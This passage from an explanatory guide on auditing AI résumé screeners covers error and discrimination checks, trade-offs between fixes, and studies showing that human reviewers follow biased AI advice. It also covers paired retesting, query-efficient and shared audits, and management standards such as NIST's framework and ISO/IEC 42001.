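To check for errors, the organisation takes a random sample of real summaries and measures the share with at least one false statement or serious omission. If that share is about 2%, a sample of 750 will estimate it to within 1 percentage point. Comparing error rates between men and women takes a larger sample, as in the earlier example of the missing licences.

Recruiting staff should own the check for factual errors, since they know what an electrician's licence looks like and can correct a summary the same day. Someone outside the hiring team should own the discrimination test, because its results may require the company to change how the team works.

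A tool can pass a discrimination check and still give people wrong information. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, a 2026 study, checked for both problems in a tool that helps courts review debt cases. Accuracy differed by less than 0.02 on average between versions of 155 cases that signalled different demographic groups. But the tool still made mistakes, and people tended to accept them more often than they should have, though the differences were small.

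A screener can also pass a name test because it makes little use of the résumé's content. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight AI platforms with fictitious résumés. Grok 3, now long out of date, gave two of the three résumés the same score whatever the name. For a human resources job, it also gave a suitable candidate 92 out of 100, a manager of a bank's call-centre team 92 and a finance manager 89. Checking the summaries might not have caught this either, because a summary can be accurate even when the score is useless. The company should therefore run some deliberately unsuitable applications and confirm that they score lower.

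### Fixes that cause the other problem

Reducing discrimination can make a model less accurate. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues built software to predict who would do well at an arithmetic task. When they removed gender and nationality from its inputs, its accuracy fell from 0.913 to 0.845. They trained the model on data from only 528 people and had no separate test set, so the true loss may be different. As the *Manhart* case shows, an employer could not lawfully keep sex as an input just because it improved the predictions. But the employer should know how much accuracy it loses by removing sex, and look for legitimate information that could replace that input.

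Reducing factual errors can also create discrimination. Suppose the screener sometimes invents licences, so the company restricts it to those it can find in the state's register. This stops the inventions, but the register lists some electricians under a former surname, and women change their surnames more often than men. The rate of missing licences rises from 1% to 4% for women and stays at 1% for men. An error report that counted only false statements would show a clear improvement. Retrieval, which caused the racial gap in the imagined paired test above, carries the same risk.

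Each fix should therefore trigger both checks, even if only one of them failed.

### Whether a human reviewer catches the bias

Many employers rely on recruiters to correct the software. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they rejected nobody without human review.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether such review works. They recruited 528 people online and analysed 1,526 screening decisions. In each, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two were white men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with similarly strong résumés, and one was unqualified. Anyone who left out the unqualified candidate therefore had to favour one racial group. The researchers simulated the AI's advice to control how biased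 it was.

| Advice for high-status jobs | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Always favoured white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Never favoured white candidates | 0% | 9% |

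The moderate bias towards white candidates came from running résumés through three real language models. Participants reproduced this bias almost exactly, and they resisted only slightly when the bias was total. Some followed the advice even though they called it poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand seemed to make people about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak support for bias training.

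The experiment probably exaggerates how much recruiters defer to software. The qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could follow the advice without choosing a weaker candidate, and the participants were not professional recruiters choosing future colleagues. But a biased score is most likely to decide the outcome when candidates are similar.

Gaudeul and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who chose between pairs of job or loan applicants with advice from software and earned more if they chose well. One version of the software used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the other ignored both. The researchers told participants which version they had and that the first might lead them to discriminate. Participants followed the two versions' advice equally often.

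These professionals followed the software far less often than Wilson and colleagues' volunteers did. Even when it clearly recommended an applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. The software's bias still affected their choices. Without any advice, they favoured women. With the neutral software that preference disappeared, and with the biased software they favoured men. The neutral software did not remove their preference by nationality, because they overrode its recommendations in favour of the applicants they already preferred.

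Field data from Jobindex are more encouraging. Kaya, who works there, and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs for which recruiters could either look at a list of AI recommendations or skip it and search by themselves. They compared the share of available women whom recruiters contacted with the share of available men:

- **The AI's top recommendations alone:** 0.70
- **Recruiters who skipped the recommendations:** 0.81
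- **Recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched:** 0.85

Recruiters who used the list chose some people from it and found others afterwards. The ratio was 0.79 for the people chosen from the list and 0.88 for those found afterwards. These recruiters could search a database of over 180,000 people and usually contacted about 20 per job, while a recruiter who sees only the screener's summaries can't find anyone the screener rejected. The recruiters also decided when to use the AI, often based on how hard the job seemed, so differences between jobs could explain part of the result. The ratios do not adjust for qualifications.

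A reviewer can also add bias by overriding good recommendations. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, cites research by Stevenson and Doleac in which a defendant's race helped predict when judges departed from an algorithm's recommendation, and Black defendants received longer sentences. Reviewers may also miss the worst recommendations. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people were less likely to intervene when recommendations were least accurate.

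Warning people about possible bias in an AI's advice might help them make fairer decisions. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people without legal training to decide parole cases alone, with AI advice, or with AI advice and a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. People who saw the chart showed less bias by sex and ethnicity than when they decided alone, but only marginally less than with the advice and no chart. The researchers had balanced the advice and generated the charts at random, so the experiment cannot show whether a warning helps people correct biased advice.

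The company can test how the score affects its own recruiters by hiding it on a random tenth of files and comparing whom they choose with and without it. It should also log every override and check whether recruiters reinstate rejected applicants from one group more often than another.

### Comparing the fixes

Removing names is easy and stops the model from responding to the name itself. In Young and Matthews' emergency cases, removing the name, sex and age reduced one model's changed ratings almost to its noise floor. Removing names does much less to reduce unequal outcomes, as Gaebler and colleagues found with the teaching applicants. Jobindex's gender gap also persisted even though recruiters could not see candidates' names, photos or gender.

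Fairness instructions in the prompt are just as easy to add, but their effects are less predictable. They failed with Karvonen and Marks' more realistic prompts, and in Agarwal and colleagues' mortgage test they narrowed some gaps and widened others. An instruction is worth trying only if the company then reruns the paired test with the complete prompt.

Changing the model can have a large effect, because models often differ on the same task, as Roy and colleagues' name tests showed. But a company that chose a model only for its small name gap could end up with one like Grok 3, which hardly distinguished between candidates. A new model also needs a new cut-off and a full audit. Editing a model's internal representations reduced gaps more consistently than instructions did, but most employers cannot edit a rented model this way.

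When the records show a disparity, the most useful fix is often a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another version of the process that works about as well and excludes fewer people. To find one, the company needs a measure of how well each version works. Suppose experienced recruiters rate 1,000 past applications without seeing the screener's scores, and the company then compares three versions:

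| Version | Strong applicants who pass | All applicants who pass | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current screener | 80% | 30% | 0.74 |
| No penalty for employment gaps | 79% | 30% | 0.88 |
| Current screener with a cut-off of 3 | 92% | 55% | 0.90 |

Dropping the penalty loses almost no strong applicants and gives recruiters no extra files to read. Lowering the cut-off helps women slightly more but nearly doubles the recruiters' work. A separate, lower cut-off for women would also raise the ratio, but it would be disparate treatment.

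There is some evidence that such alternatives exist. Webster cites an analysis by Kassir and colleagues of 60 hiring models that were designed with fairness as a goal and assessed about 400,000 candidates. The impact ratio was 0.93 for Black applicants compared with white ones and 0.98 for women compared with men. The researchers had ties to the platform, and these ratios are averages across many jobs. Recruiters' ratings can also be misleading. If recruiters undervalue older applicants, a screener that agrees with them will look accurate. Webster also describes work by Sariola and colleagues in which hiring software seemed unbiased after they adjusted the data but still showed a 10% disparity once they corrected the test data for past discrimination.

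### Retesting

Suppose the company stops the screener from retrieving notes on past hires and tests it on another 1,200 pairs, made from new applications. The screener now passes only the white-named version in 31 pairs and only the Black-named version in 27. The gap is 0.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.9 to 1.6. The fix seems to have worked, but the screener has not yet passed the audit, because a gap of more than 1 point is still plausible. Ruling out a small gap takes far more pairs than detecting a moderate one. If the true gap is zero and 5% of pairs disagree, the company needs about 4,300 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that any gap is smaller than 1 point.

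The company should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, prompt, cut-off or documents. It should also repeat them on a fixed schedule, because outcomes can change even if the software stays the same. At Jobindex, the ratio for the AI's top recommendations rose by about 0.002 a month for 27 months although nobody retrained the model. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the mix of people in the database had changed. WIDE+ (2025), a European feminist network, reports from the FINDHR research project that even well-tested hiring systems may discriminate in real use. It says the project developed a protocol for monitoring these systems after launch.

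### Using fewer queries

An outside auditor may have to pay for every query or work within a vendor's limit. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, developed a method that chooses the most informative cases. It estimates the difference between two groups in how well a model ranks correct cases above incorrect ones:

1. Query the model on a small, balanced set of cases.
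2. Train two small stand-in models that approximately reproduce all the scores so far. Make one show the largest possible gap between the groups and the other the smallest.
3. Query the real model on the cases where the two stand-ins disagree most.
4. Retrain the stand-ins and repeat until their two gaps are close together, then report the midpoint.

Hartmann and colleagues first tried this on a hateful-comment detector that they had made strongly biased. The method needed 144 queries on average to get within 0.02 of the true gap, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling balanced by group. For GPT-4.1-mini, which had to identify people's professions from biographies, the figures were 340 and 1,748. With a looser tolerance of 0.05, the reduction for GPT-4.1-mini was small, from 212 queries to 148.

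The method requires each person's group and the right answer for each case. Biographies have a right answer, but a résumé score usually does not, so the method is more useful for checking whether a screener identifies licences equally well for men and women than for checking whether its scores are fair. An employer with its own copy of the system can usually run more pairs instead.

### Sharing an audit

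Several employers that use the same model could combine their results without showing each other any applications. In Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, each auditor shares four counts: how many people from groups A and B it tested, and how many in each group received a favourable decision. The auditors add up the counts and calculate:

gap = (all favourable decisions for A / everyone in A) − (all favourable decisions for B / everyone in B)

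This gives the same answer as one auditor with all the applications. For hiring, however, that may be the wrong answer:

| | Group A passes | Group B passes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 8 of 10 (80%) | 45 of 90 (50%) | A ahead by 30 points |
| Employer 2 | 27 of 90 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | A ahead by 10 points |
| Combined | 35 of 100 (35%) | 47 of 100 (47%) | B ahead by 12 points |

Both employers' screeners pass group A at a higher rate, but group A has the lower pass rate in the combined figures because most of group A applied to the stricter employer. The combined figures are correct for Biswas and colleagues, who want to know how a model treats a whole population. Employers that want to know how it treats applicants for the same job could share paired-test results instead. Each pair is the same application under two names, so adding up the pairs that favour each name cannot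 reverse the result in this way.

Sharing also lets auditors cheat. In one simulation, two dishonest auditors among 20 honest ones made a biased model look fair by inventing their counts. Biswas and colleagues' system, Auditopus, limits how many queries each auditor can report per round and gives less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent with their earlier ones. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, no very or moderately unfair model passed as fair. Models close to the fairness limit were harder to judge. The system assumes that dishonest auditors do not coordinate and that the vendor answers test queries the same way as ordinary ones.

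### Independence and access

Biswas and colleagues treat a model's answers as the only evidence an outsider can trust, since an outsider cannot verify the vendor's documents. An employer's staff can see much more, including the prompt, the retrieved files and what recruiters did with each score. But a hiring manager who chose the screener has an interest in a good audit result.

A company can get some of both advantages by having someone outside the hiring team set the limits and keep the test files, while an external auditor reruns a random sample and reports directly to senior management. The vendor contract should provide for notice of model changes, a score for every applicant, and permission to rerun stored files and publish the results. The pymetrics agreement shows that a vendor will sometimes give up the power to block publication.

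### Management standards and actual practice

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, first published in January 2023, divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. It recommends that organisations evaluate fairness and bias, document the results and involve assessors who did not build the system. Organisations decide which groups to compare, which measures to use and how large a gap is unacceptable. Wilson and colleagues cite the framework among the guidance that favours human involvement in AI decisions, but their results suggest that such involvement is a weak safeguard unless someone tests it.

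ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, and companies can be certified under it. It requires an AI policy, clear responsibilities, risk assessments, assessments of how systems affect people, internal audits and regular management reviews. It sets no limit on how much a system's results may differ between groups. A certificate is therefore evidence that a company has a process for finding problems, but it is not evidence that a particular screener passed a paired test.

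There is little public evidence of how firms audit their own systems. Webster cites a survey of more than 100 industry professionals in which fairness was often a "second-class quality aspect", behind priorities such as accuracy and security. He also cites a Harvard Business School study in which 88% of executives believed their job-application software was filtering out qualified candidates. Many companies therefore suspect a problem that an audit could measure.

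Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals from their experiment. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that they often put company interests ahead of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software, and said they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well. A company could give its recruiters this guidance and feedback by writing down when they should override a score and showing them the audit's results for their own decisions.
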